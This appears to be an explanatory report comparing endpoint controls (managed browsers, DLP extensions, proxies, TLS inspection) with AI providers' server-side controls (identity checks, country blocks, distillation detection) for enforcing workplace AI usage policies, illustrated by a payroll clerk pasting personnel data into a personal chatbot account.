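# Enforcing AI usage policy on the user's device instead of at the AI provider

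## The points at which AI use can be controlled

An AI usage policy is a set of rules about how people may use artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots. Employers, schools and states write these policies and can try to enforce them in two places. Provider-side control works on the servers of the company that runs the AI model. An endpoint is the device on which a person uses AI, such as a laptop or phone. Endpoint enforcement works on that device, in the browser or on the company network, before any data reach the provider.

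An employer can configure a laptop it owns, but only the provider decides what its servers check, refuse or keep. Employers run into this limit mostly through shadow AI, which is the use of AI tools or accounts at work without the employer's approval. In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the practice widespread. It cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. That figure counts anyone who had ever used such a tool, and doesn't measure how often people use them or what they type.

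Suppose a payroll clerk wants to use a chatbot to check an overtime calculation. The clerk's employer pays for a business account with the chatbot, and its policy allows staff to put personnel records only into that account. On a company laptop, the clerk copies an employee's record (name, Social Security number, bank details, salary) and pastes it into a personal account with the same chatbot. The employer has approved the chatbot, and checking overtime is ordinary work, but putting the record into the personal account breaks the policy.

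### From the keyboard to the model and back

The user types a prompt into an application, such as a chatbot's web page open in a browser. At this point, the page's code, the browser and any browser extension with permission to read the page can read the text. The chatbot's provider writes the page and another company usually writes the browser, but an employer can configure the browser to apply the employer's rules. Microsoft's *Deploy Endpoint and Browser DLP Policies for AI Data Locations* describes how the Edge browser can detect sensitive data in a prompt and block it before the text goes to the AI service.

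The operating system, such as Windows or macOS, runs underneath the application and handles the keyboard, the clipboard and the files. Software at this level can also read the text. The owner of a private computer decides what runs here, but the employer decides on a managed device, whose settings and software an organisation controls remotely. Many employers install data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects data leaving the organisation and logs, warns about or blocks what its rules forbid. On Windows computers enrolled in Microsoft's DLP service, the software can warn or stop a user who tries to share sensitive information with an outside AI site in a browser.

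Some operating-system rules work without inspecting the text. On Macs that an organisation manages, an administrator can switch off the outside AI services that Siri uses, which Apple's *Device management restrictions for Mac computers* lists as ChatGPT and Google Lens. The administrator can also leave such a service on but allow only one workspace (a single organisation's area within the service). These settings govern AI that Apple has built into the system, and would not affect a chatbot in a browser tab, such as the one the payroll clerk is using. They also depend on how much control the employer has over the machine. A newer version of the switch, for macOS 26.4 and later, works only on fully enrolled devices and not on employees' own, as the device-management company Relution explains in *External Intelligence Settings*.

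When the clerk presses Enter, the browser encrypts the prompt with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web traffic, and sends it over the company network. The employer runs this network, but its equipment cannot read the encrypted prompt. The name of the site usually stays readable. *RFC 9849*, an internet standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes that name as perhaps the most sensitive item that the current version of TLS leaves unencrypted. An administrator could use it to learn that the clerk's laptop had contacted the chatbot, and when, but not which account the clerk was using, because the business and personal accounts share the same address.

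An employer can see more by decrypting the traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again. This is called TLS inspection (CISA, *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory*, 2019) or TLS interception. Administrators can then see the full address of each page instead of only the site's name, and can allow one part of a site while blocking another (Google Cloud, *TLS inspection overview*).

Beyond the company's own connection, the prompt crosses the networks of internet service providers. A government can order these providers to block a site, but they cannot read the prompt and may no longer be able to see the site's name either. The standard by Rescorla and colleagues, which the RFC Editor announced in March 2026, defines Encrypted Client Hello, an extension of TLS. The browser uses it to encrypt the part of its opening message that contains the site's real name, leaving visible only the name of a server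 that receives traffic for many sites. An observer can tell which hosting company the laptop has contacted, but not which of that company's sites.

The concealment is incomplete. Before connecting, a computer looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and an unencrypted lookup reveals the site. The numerical address also reveals the site if no other site shares it. Rescorla and colleagues note that administrators in a managed company may be able to turn the extension off through group policy, the settings they push out to the company's computers. Internet service providers don't administer their customers' laptops, so the extension probably weakens blocking by a state more than blocking by an employer.

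The text becomes readable again at the provider's servers, because the model has to process it. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, states that a limited number of its staff and contractors may access users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. The company asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review or use. It may train on content from personal accounts, depending on the user's settings, but by default it does not train on content from business workspaces.

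The clerk's choice of account therefore matters even if the same model answers either way. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* for consumers does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers, whose contracts cover it instead. Because the clerk used a consumer account, the consumer policy applies to the employee's record, and the employer has no contract to rely on. The clerk can delete the chat, but the employer cannot. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the account and stripped it of identifying details, or must keep it for security or legal reasons.

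An employer that is the provider's customer can sometimes set its own rules on the provider's servers. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, an administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that the service applies to the prompts staff type. Such a rule covers only the service the employer pays for, so it does not apply when staff use personal accounts elsewhere.

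The answer comes back by the same route, encrypted on the way and readable once it reaches the laptop, where the provider's control ends. Microsoft points out that rules inside the AI service do not govern what happens on the device or in the browser after a user has retrieved the content, and a person barred from feeding a document to Copilot may still be able to open, copy, print or upload it. Microsoft sells controls for both the service and the device, so it has an interest in recommending both. But the limitation is real, because software on a distant server cannot stop a laptop from printing.

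### A proxy on the network or on the laptop

Much of the inspection on the user's side happens in a proxy, a server or program that lets an organisation inspect or change outgoing web traffic as it passes through. A proxy can run on a separate server or on the user's laptop. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers both, describing a proxy as "an intermediary device or program" between a client and a server.

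The security company Akamai sells a program that an administrator can set up either as the laptop's declared web proxy or as a proxy that intercepts traffic, according to Akamai's *ETP Client for web traffic*. The HTTP standard, *RFC 9110 HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), makes the same distinction. It defines a proxy as one that the client has chosen, usually through its local settings, and says that an "interception proxy" redirects traffic without the client choosing it. The distinction matters less on a managed laptop, because the employer controls the settings through which the client "chooses".

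A proxy on the office network or on an employee's laptop counts as part of the user's side, since it applies the employer's rules to the prompt before the provider receives it and does not need the provider's help. Its location determines which traffic it covers. A proxy on the office network handles traffic from any device connected there but misses a laptop that connects directly from a hotel. A proxy on the laptop works wherever the laptop is used but does not cover the employee's own phone.

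A single product can enforce rules both on the device and in the cloud. Forcepoint's *Deploying SmartEdge Agent* describes software that applies web rules on the laptop, without first sending traffic to a network appliance or cloud service. If the employer turns on DLP for uploads, however, the software sends uploads to Forcepoint's cloud for checking, while ordinary page requests still go straight to the internet. A chatbot prompt normally travels as an upload, so an employer that used this feature to catch the pasted payroll record would be sending its staff's prompts through Forcepoint's servers.

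### When the model is on the laptop too

Some AI use involves no provider. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the files of an open-weight model and run it. Those files contain the model's weights, which *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes as the numbers that encode what the model has learned and guide how it turns an input into a response. If the clerk ran such a model on the laptop, the prompt would pass from the application to the operating system and back without entering the network.

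Only the controls on the laptop would then apply. A proxy might have stopped the original download, but the files can also arrive on a memory stick. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it. The mistake with the payroll record would be less dangerous here, because the data would never leave the company's machine. This case is harder for an employer or a state that objects to what a person does with AI, not to where the data go.

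### Four kinds of rule

An employer's AI policy can contain several kinds of rule, and a control that enforces one may be useless for another. In Communications of the ACM's *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, David Kuo, an executive director at the bank Wells Fargo, advises companies to write down which AI tools they want staff to use and what data is permitted. The first is a tool rule and the second is a data rule. A policy may also contain an account rule, which says whose login people must use, and a purpose rule, which says what they may use the AI for. The table shows where someone could in principle check each kind of rule when the model runs at an outside provider.

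| | On the laptop | Company network, no decryption | Proxy that decrypts | Internet service provider | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool rule** | Yes | By site name | Yes | By site name, unless hidden | Has no list of the tools the employer approves |
| **Account rule** | Yes | No | Yes | No | Knows the account, not the employer's rule |
| **Data rule** | Yes | No | Yes | No | Can read the data, does not know what the employer restricts |
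| **Purpose rule** | By guessing from the text | No | By guessing from the text | No | By guessing from the conversation |

Tool rules are the easiest to check, since the name of a site or an installed program is often enough, but keeping the list of tools complete is harder. In the statement reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's David Chismon warned that organisations cannot hope to block connections to every possible AI tool, and advised them to talk openly with staff about the tools they want. A tool rule would not have caught the payroll clerk, because the clerk was using an approved chatbot.

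To enforce a rule about which accounts employees may use, a control has to identify the signed-in account, and that information is inside the encrypted traffic. Software in the browser can read it, as can a proxy that decrypts the traffic. The AI provider knows which account sent the prompt, but an ordinary login doesn't show that the person is at work or that their employer forbids personal accounts. Some companies therefore have their proxy add a header to each web request listing the organisations whose accounts the provider should admit.

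Data rules need access to the text and a description of what to look for. Microsoft's *Use Network Data Security to help prevent sharing sensitive information* describes a case similar to the clerk's. An imaginary company wants to stop its finance staff from sending Social Security numbers, bank account numbers or documents marked confidential to AI apps that it does not manage. It applies the rule at the network because staff use various browsers, locally installed AI apps and add-ins for Office, and a rule inside one browser would miss the rest. The feature is still in preview, and with Microsoft's own network service it covers only uploaded files. It might stop the clerk from attaching the payroll record as a file, but preventing the clerk from pasting the record as text would require a different control, such as a compatible product from another vendor.

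Rules about purpose are the hardest to enforce because no field in a web request records why someone is asking. Suppose the policy allows AI for checking pay but forbids it for choosing whom to dismiss. A clerk could paste the same salary records for either task. Software that reads the prompt may distinguish the tasks if the question is explicit, and the AI provider, which has the whole conversation, can guess better than a filter that examines one message. But neither has much evidence of the purpose if a manager asks only for a neutral ranking of staff by cost and decides whom to dismiss later in a meeting.

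When the clerk pastes the record, the AI provider receives it along with the account name, but does not know that the employer's rule forbids entering that record through that account. The employer wrote the rule, but cannot detect the violation unless it has installed software on the laptop or decrypts the traffic leaving it.

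## What AI providers can enforce on their own servers

The provider that received the payroll record has its own rules about who may have an account and how they may use the model. It can enforce these rules at several points, starting at sign-up. An employer benefits when the provider's rules happen to match its own, or when it pays for a business account with controls.

### Sign-up and identity checks

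Providers can learn little about who is using an account from an email address or phone number, and in 2025 and 2026 the large providers began asking some users for more. *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI began in April 2025 by asking for identity verification from organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model). Someone has to submit a physical identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to register many organisations under one person's name.

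In January 2026 OpenAI added a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor. It uses the age of the account, the hours and patterns of use, and the user's stated age. ChatGPT then withholds potentially harmful content from anyone the model flags. An adult flagged by mistake can lift the restriction with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the region. In June a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for a document and a live video selfie, which suggests the checks were spreading.

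Under a privacy policy change that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may ask users for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template. A spokesperson said that these identity checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The policy seems to allow identity checks in other cases too. 新智元 lists the use of certain features, platform integrity checks, and security and compliance as reasons for them.

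Persona, a contractor, holds the documents and selfies from identity checks, and Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists employee badges among the documents Anthropic refuses. The check establishes a person's legal identity, so the provider would learn the payroll clerk's name but not the clerk's employer.

In October 2026 several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the company was excluding people by passport wherever they lived, which it could not do by checking where they connected from.

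### Blocking by country

The older way to exclude users is by location. After releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI refused access to people in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. To open an account, a user needed a phone number and an IP address (the numerical address of an internet connection, which shows roughly where it is), both from permitted countries. In July 2024 the company took further steps against API traffic from unsupported territories because it kept detecting such traffic from China.

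*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether this block had kept scientists from using ChatGPT. The study is dated, since its data end in March 2024 and concern an early model, GPT-3.5, but it remains one of the few measurements of a country block.

The researchers could not see who had an account, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientific writing. GPT-3.5 overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts that scientists had written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to tell the two versions apart. The classifier averages the probabilities from four standard algorithms and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average is above 0.5. They then applied it to preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal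 publishes them. About 234,000 came from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and about 106,000 from arXiv, which mostly covers computer science, physics and mathematics.

By August 2023 the classifier was labelling about 12.6% of abstracts as ChatGPT-assisted. In tests on abstracts from the biomedical servers, it wrongly flagged 2.1% of the unassisted ones and missed 3.7% of the AI-polished ones. For arXiv abstracts, those error rates were 3.9% and 7.3%. Correcting for both kinds of error would lower the overall estimate to roughly 10 or 11%.

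Use was higher where OpenAI barred ChatGPT. In August 2023 it was estimated at about 22% for preprints from China and 11% for those from countries with access. The paper's abstract gives the overall gap as 7.7%, without specifying whether this is relative or in percentage points. Percentage points fit the results far better, because the regressions, which adjust for subject and month, give a gap of 7.9 percentage points on the biomedical servers and 2.2 on arXiv. A relative increase of 7.7% on a base of about 12% would be less than one point.

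The gap had not yet appeared in the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot of its kind. Use in papers on the biomedical servers was the same in countries with and without access. On arXiv it was 2.1 points lower in the barred countries, but the difference was not statistically significant. Assigning each paper to the country of its first or last author makes the arXiv shortfall slightly larger and statistically significant, so the block may have slowed adoption a little. But before ChatGPT existed, the classifier already flagged 4.45% of arXiv abstracts from countries with access and only 2.77% from barred countries, so false alarms could explain most of the shortfall.

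Bao and colleagues found no evidence that higher demand had hidden an effect of the block. Scientists in the barred countries might have wanted ChatGPT more, for help with writing in English, so the study also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use in the first ten weeks did not differ significantly between countries with and without access, and over the whole period it was again 2.2 points higher in the barred countries.

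This comparison removes the most obvious difference in demand, but others may remain. China supplied over 80% of the preprints from barred countries, and it may differ from its neighbours in ways unrelated to access. Scientists may also be more determined than other users, since they need to publish in English. Still, the estimate of 22% in China shows that the block did not keep use low, whatever the figure would have been without it. The researchers think the likely reason was a market in accounts and connections that appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch, though they did not measure that market.

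A shorter test comes from Italy, whose data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban four weeks later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban began and four after.

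The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italians' output, though it slightly reduced how often they closed issues, which are logged bugs or tasks. In the ban's first two working days, less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by around 50% in those two days, based on about 8,000 users. The later paper supersedes that figure.

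Within days of the ban, Italians searched Google much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses, also jumped. The small effect on output is hard to interpret because many programmers may have kept using ChatGPT, and those who stopped may not have needed it much. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people may have evaded the ban mainly on personal devices. If so, the block worked best on computers that an employer also controlled.

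### From single prompts to patterns across accounts

The provider can run a classifier on each prompt before the model answers it, and on each answer before the user sees it. It can refuse the request, restrict the user's account or pass the case to staff. Classifiers work best when the text itself reveals the forbidden purpose, as a request for help with a biological weapon might. They work less well for the many forbidden uses in which each prompt looks ordinary on its own.

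One example is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems. Anthropic also does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

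That is roughly 700 exchanges per account. An account that spread them over several weeks would look much like a busy programmer's. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any customer might write. The company became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts also shared payment methods or synchronized their requests.

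Anthropic has since built classifiers for these patterns and tools to detect coordination across large numbers of accounts. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

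Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the case to argue for US export controls on chips, so it had reasons to publicise the campaigns. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

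If the agencies are right, publicity and countermeasures did not end the practice. The agencies say some of Z.AI's collection from newer OpenAI and Anthropic models took place as late as mid-2026, months after Anthropic had described its defences. They advise AI companies to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum use, to combine information across providers, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Honest customers whom a classifier flagged by mistake could then get worse answers without knowing it.

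China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

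The commerce ministry has a point about distillation, which Anthropic and the US agencies describe as legitimate in itself. But its statement, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the alleged fraudulent accounts. Those accounts matter more to a provider trying to enforce its terms than whether distillation is normal, because, if they existed, they would show that people it had excluded were using its service on a large scale.

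### Suspension and the cost of getting around it

A provider can suspend an account that it decides has broken its rules. Anthropic concedes that this achieves little against an organised opponent, because a new account replaces each banned one. In one case, a network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Defenders of provider-side control can reply that detection and suspension still make evasion harder, because an excluded company has to pay intermediaries, keep replacing accounts and risk losing access mid-project. These obstacles evidently did not deter the companies in the US advisory. The agencies concluded that distillation had saved these companies time and money, partly because their developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

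Making a service harder to access may deter casual users more than others. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that bans can discourage people who would have used a service only occasionally. They found no such drop in use among scientists, but a scientist who wants help with a paper in English has a stronger motive than someone who is just curious.

The reply's other claim, that detection leaves evidence, has more support. Anthropic used details of the requests to trace some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A network filter that silently drops a connection would not have produced a comparable record.

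Such evidence has had limited results so far. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials raised the collection of model output with Chinese regulators. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Distillation is not illegal, according to the same report. Even if a provider proves that someone broke its terms, it may find no authority willing to punish them.

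Suspension also cannot recover answers that a distiller has already saved, or remove the payroll record from the provider's servers. The clerk would be unlikely to be suspended anyway, because a single paste by a paying customer resembles millions of permitted ones.

### Tools for business customers

A company that buys a business version of a chatbot gains some control on the provider's servers, but only over its own workspace. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes a compliance interface that lets the customer retrieve time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, the chatbot's stored memories and a list of users. Since December 2025, OpenAI has also supplied logs of sign-ins, administrators' actions and use of Codex, its programming tool. The logs arrive within minutes, in files that nobody can alter.

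Data loss prevention products from other companies can connect to this interface, search the conversations for personal, health or financial data, and delete what they find, but only after the prompt has reached OpenAI. If the payroll clerk had pasted the record into the business account, as the employer's policy allows, the interface would have recorded it. It records nothing from the clerk's personal account, so it would give the employer no record of the forbidden paste.

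OpenAI also lets an employer connect the workspace to its staff directory, so people who leave the company lose their business accounts. Administrators can list the outside sites that custom versions of ChatGPT in the workspace may contact. This limits where the provider's own service sends data, and software on a laptop could not observe those transfers.

A customer can also restrict access by network address. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a setting for Enterprise and Edu workspaces that refuses requests from any address the customer has not listed. Someone with a stolen password could still sign in from an unlisted address but could not load new data from the workspace. If a company lists only its own addresses, employees working from a hotel have to connect through the company network, where the company can apply its other controls.

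The setting protects the business account from outsiders, but it doesn't stop people from using personal accounts on the company's laptops. To block those accounts, the employer needs the provider to cooperate in another way, such as by enforcing an account restriction header that the employer's proxy adds to web traffic.

ChatGPT Enterprise customers can also choose how long OpenAI keeps their data. A short retention period leaves less for a thief to steal or a court to demand, but it also leaves the employer less to examine after an incident. If the employer has already exported the logs, it can still examine them, but those copies remain on its own systems after OpenAI deletes the originals.

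### What the provider sees and what the employer sees

The provider receives every prompt sent to its service, whatever device it comes from. If a clerk takes a record home and pastes it into the service from a private phone, the employer's software cannot monitor the prompt, but the provider still receives it. The provider can also compare the clerk's account with millions of others, which no employer has the data to do. Anthropic needed this kind of comparison to recognise distillation campaigns.

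The provider can read the text a user submits but knows much less about the circumstances. A classifier can recognise a Social Security number, but the person pasting it might be a clerk breaking a rule, an accountant with a client's permission or someone filling in their own tax form. Software on the user's laptop can apply the employer's rule, and may also be able to read a confidentiality label on the source document.

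Each provider also sees only its own service. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another, and neither company will know about the other attempt. An employer that monitors the laptop or the network can see that the same person visited both. The US agencies want providers to close this gap by sharing information, which seems reasonable for networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts. To catch someone like the payroll clerk this way, providers would have to share details of what individual customers type, which a breach of an office rule would hardly justify.

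## Browser extensions and managed browsers

An employer can catch the payroll clerk's paste most directly in the browser. It can use an extension, a small program that adds functions to a browser, or a managed browser, which an organisation configures to apply its rules.

### From the text box to the verdict

The employer first has to get the software onto the laptop. Administrators can force-install an extension in every browser the organisation manages, without the user choosing it. GAT Labs' *Quick guide to data loss prevention for Google Chrome* recommends force-installing the company's own product, which monitors what people type, paste, upload and download on every site they visit. A managed browser already contains the inspection code, and the administrator turns it on in the settings.

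The software then has to recognise that the clerk has opened an AI site, usually by checking the page's address against a list of apps or a category of sites. An extension reads the text by inserting code, called a content script, into the pages the user visits. The script can pass what it reads to a background process that runs whenever the extension is active (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, *Big Help or Big Brother?*, 2025). A managed browser doesn't need a content script because it handles the pasted text, the files and the outgoing request itself.

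Next, a rule engine compares the text with descriptions of forbidden data, such as the format of a Social Security number. The engine may run on the laptop or in the vendor's cloud. Depending on the result, the software logs the prompt and sends it, warns the clerk, removes the sensitive parts, or blocks the prompt.

This check takes time. According to Google's *Set Chrome Enterprise connector policies for Chrome Enterprise Premium*, administrators can choose whether Chrome holds back pasted text until the scan finishes or inserts it immediately, in which case the clerk may press Enter before Chrome can block the text. Administrators also choose whether Chrome refuses a paste when the scan fails, for instance because the server is unreachable. Refusing it would interrupt legitimate work during an outage, but accepting it would let text through unchecked.

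### What three vendors document

The table compares three products. Edge for Business is Microsoft's browser for organisations, and works with Purview, Microsoft's DLP service. Chrome Enterprise Premium is a paid addition to Google's browser. Prisma Browser is made by Palo Alto Networks, a security company. The details for Edge and Chrome come from Microsoft's and Google's online documentation as of June 2026, and those for Prisma come from Palo Alto Networks' undated *GenAI Prompt*.

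| | Edge with Purview | Chrome Enterprise Premium | Prisma Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it inspects on outside AI sites** | Text and files, as the user sends them | Pasted text, uploads, downloads and printing | Prompts, as the user types or sends them |
| **Where it judges the text** | Not specified | Google's cloud | The laptop or the vendor's cloud |
| **AI sites covered** | 21 listed apps | Any address or category the administrator chooses | Chatbots, and AI tools inside office software |
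| **Systems covered** | Windows 10 and 11 | Windows, macOS, Linux, ChromeOS | Desktop browser or extension, no mobile |
| **Responses** | Allow or block, logging both | Log, warn or block | Allow, mask or block |

Microsoft's list of apps has grown quickly since 2025, when it covered only ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot, but the June 2026 list still lacks Claude. It also has more than one entry for some services, so an administrator who selects "QwenAI" but overlooks "Qwen Chat" leaves part of that service uncovered. Microsoft warns that two of the listed apps, Runway and Meta AI, sometimes send content in encoded form to changing addresses, which can interfere with enforcement.

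A rule that works only in Edge doesn't stop an employee from using the chatbot in Firefox. In March 2025, Microsoft's *New advanced data protection for BYOD and AI in Edge for Business* announced that employers could direct people to Edge when they tried to use a consumer AI app in an unmanaged browser. The current version is stricter. Once an administrator creates a rule that blocks sensitive prompts, Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, stops users covered by the rule from running Firefox and other browsers. They may be able to keep Chrome if it has Microsoft's Purview extension, but Microsoft then blocks a changing set of AI apps there, so they have to use Edge for those apps. Microsoft (2025) scheduled the automatic blocking for October 2025.

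Microsoft has both a technical and a commercial reason for this. It cannot inspect text in a browser that doesn't run its code, and when Edge blocks a prompt, the notice includes a button that sends the same prompt to Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Microsoft's *Protect your enterprise from shadow AI and more* (2026). Google gives its own chatbot a similar advantage. *Configure Chrome Enterprise Premium DLP Templates* (Rafa, 2026) describes a ready-made rule that blocks unapproved AI sites but exempts Gemini.

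Google is less clear about whether Chrome checks typed text. The events that can start a scan in Chrome are uploading, downloading, pasting, printing and visiting a page, but not typing. Yet *Future Mode Part 1* (Berschadski, 2026), a post by a Google product director, describes Chrome masking sensitive data as people type it into AI tools. Google's *Use data masking to strengthen DLP in Chrome* ties masking to page visits, for example to hide Social Security numbers when unmanaged devices visit certain addresses. An employer that needs to check typed prompts would have to test whether Chrome does so.

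The products also differ in who receives the text. Chrome must upload content to Google Cloud for analysis, as Rafa notes, so an employer trying to keep payroll data from OpenAI would be sending it to Google. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma can match patterns on the laptop without sending the prompt to an outside service, but its more advanced methods, such as classifiers built on language models, need Palo Alto's cloud.

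Prisma can also mask the sensitive parts of a prompt and let the rest go to the AI provider, using a control called Typing Guard. This control works only on the page's internal structure, and Palo Alto Networks concedes that it may miss input in some AI apps. For employers that need to stop sensitive data completely, the company recommends a separate control that works at several levels of the browser and blocks the whole prompt.

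### The payroll record in each browser

Suppose the clerk is using ChatGPT in Edge on a Windows laptop that the employer manages through Intune. Purview can recognise the Social Security number and block the record when the clerk tries to send it. The clerk would then see the button for Copilot, although the account the employer approved for personnel records is its ChatGPT business account.

The rule would not apply if the clerk used Claude, which is not on the list, or worked on a Mac. The employer's control of the laptop also matters, although Microsoft has been inconsistent about this. Its March 2026 announcement promises protection on both managed and unmanaged devices if the user has signed in to Edge with a work account, but its June documentation limits rules for outside AI apps to devices managed by Intune. Even on those devices, the rules depend on several Microsoft services working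 together. If the automatic setup fails, Purview shows an error and doesn't apply the policies in Edge until an administrator fixes the problem.

Chrome would catch the paste on more kinds of computer, but its inspection doesn't work in Incognito windows, which an administrator can disable. Chrome might miss the record if the clerk typed it in. It might also miss a short excerpt, because administrators can set a minimum length for the text Chrome sends for analysis.

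The employer's rule, however, depends on which account the clerk is using. Chrome's rules can check the signed-in account, but only for Google accounts. This check could not distinguish the clerk's two ChatGPT accounts, so the employer would have to block the record in both or neither. Prisma can distinguish accounts at ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft and Google, and for ChatGPT it can use the type of plan, among other things. The example in its documentation blocks prompts in the company's approved Claude account and allows them in personal ones. That is the opposite of what this employer needs, but the employer could presumably reverse the condition.

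Purview customers can also use Island, another managed browser, to check typed and pasted text. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview DLP*, Microsoft planned to preview this connection from March 2026 and release it fully by the end of July. It would cover the pasted text that Purview misses on Microsoft's own network service, but only if the clerk used Island's browser or extension.

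### The risk in the permissions

To check a text box for Social Security numbers, an extension has to read whatever the user has entered there, and the permission to read that text doesn't limit what the extension then does with it. Vekaria and colleagues recorded the network traffic of the ten most popular AI assistants that run as browser extensions and found that all but one relied on outside servers to produce their answers. One assistant, Merlin, collected entries from web forms, including a Social Security number typed into a US tax agency page and medical records from a university health portal.

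DLP extensions need similar access for a better reason, but an attacker who takes over one gets that access too. This happened to Cyberhaven, a California company that sells DLP software to employers. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) describes how Cyberhaven's Chrome extension can detect when someone tries to copy files from an important database to an insecure tool, then block the transfer or ask for an explanation.

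On 24 December 2024, a phishing email arrived at the support address that Cyberhaven had registered for its extension. An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page and unknowingly authorised an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension". The employee's account had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Google did not request one at this step. The application now had permission to publish in the Chrome Web Store, so the attacker didn't need the employee's password and never obtained it.

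The attacker took a clean copy of Cyberhaven's extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. It passed the store's security review and replaced the real extension, according to Cyberhaven (2024). Chrome updates extensions automatically, so customers did not have to do anything to receive it.

Cyberhaven's chief executive, Howard Ting, gives the times in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (2024):

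| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December, 01:32 | The malicious code becomes active |
| 25 December, 23:54 | Cyberhaven's security team detects it, and removes the malicious package within an hour |
| 26 December, 02:50 | The malicious code stops being active |
| 26 December, 10:09 | Cyberhaven notifies affected customers |

The attack therefore ran for more than 22 hours before anyone at the company noticed, and customers waited another ten hours for a warning. Some later said the warning had gone to spam or to the wrong people, or had never arrived.

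On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the code targeted Facebook. If the user was logged in, it sent the attacker the login cookies, the access token and details of any business and advertising accounts. It also looked for QR codes when the user clicked on a Facebook page, which Cyberhaven believes was a way around Facebook's login checks. The technical analysis found only Facebook addresses among the targets, although Ting also mentioned AI platforms. The code sent a fixed message to a ChatGPT address but apparently did nothing with the reply.

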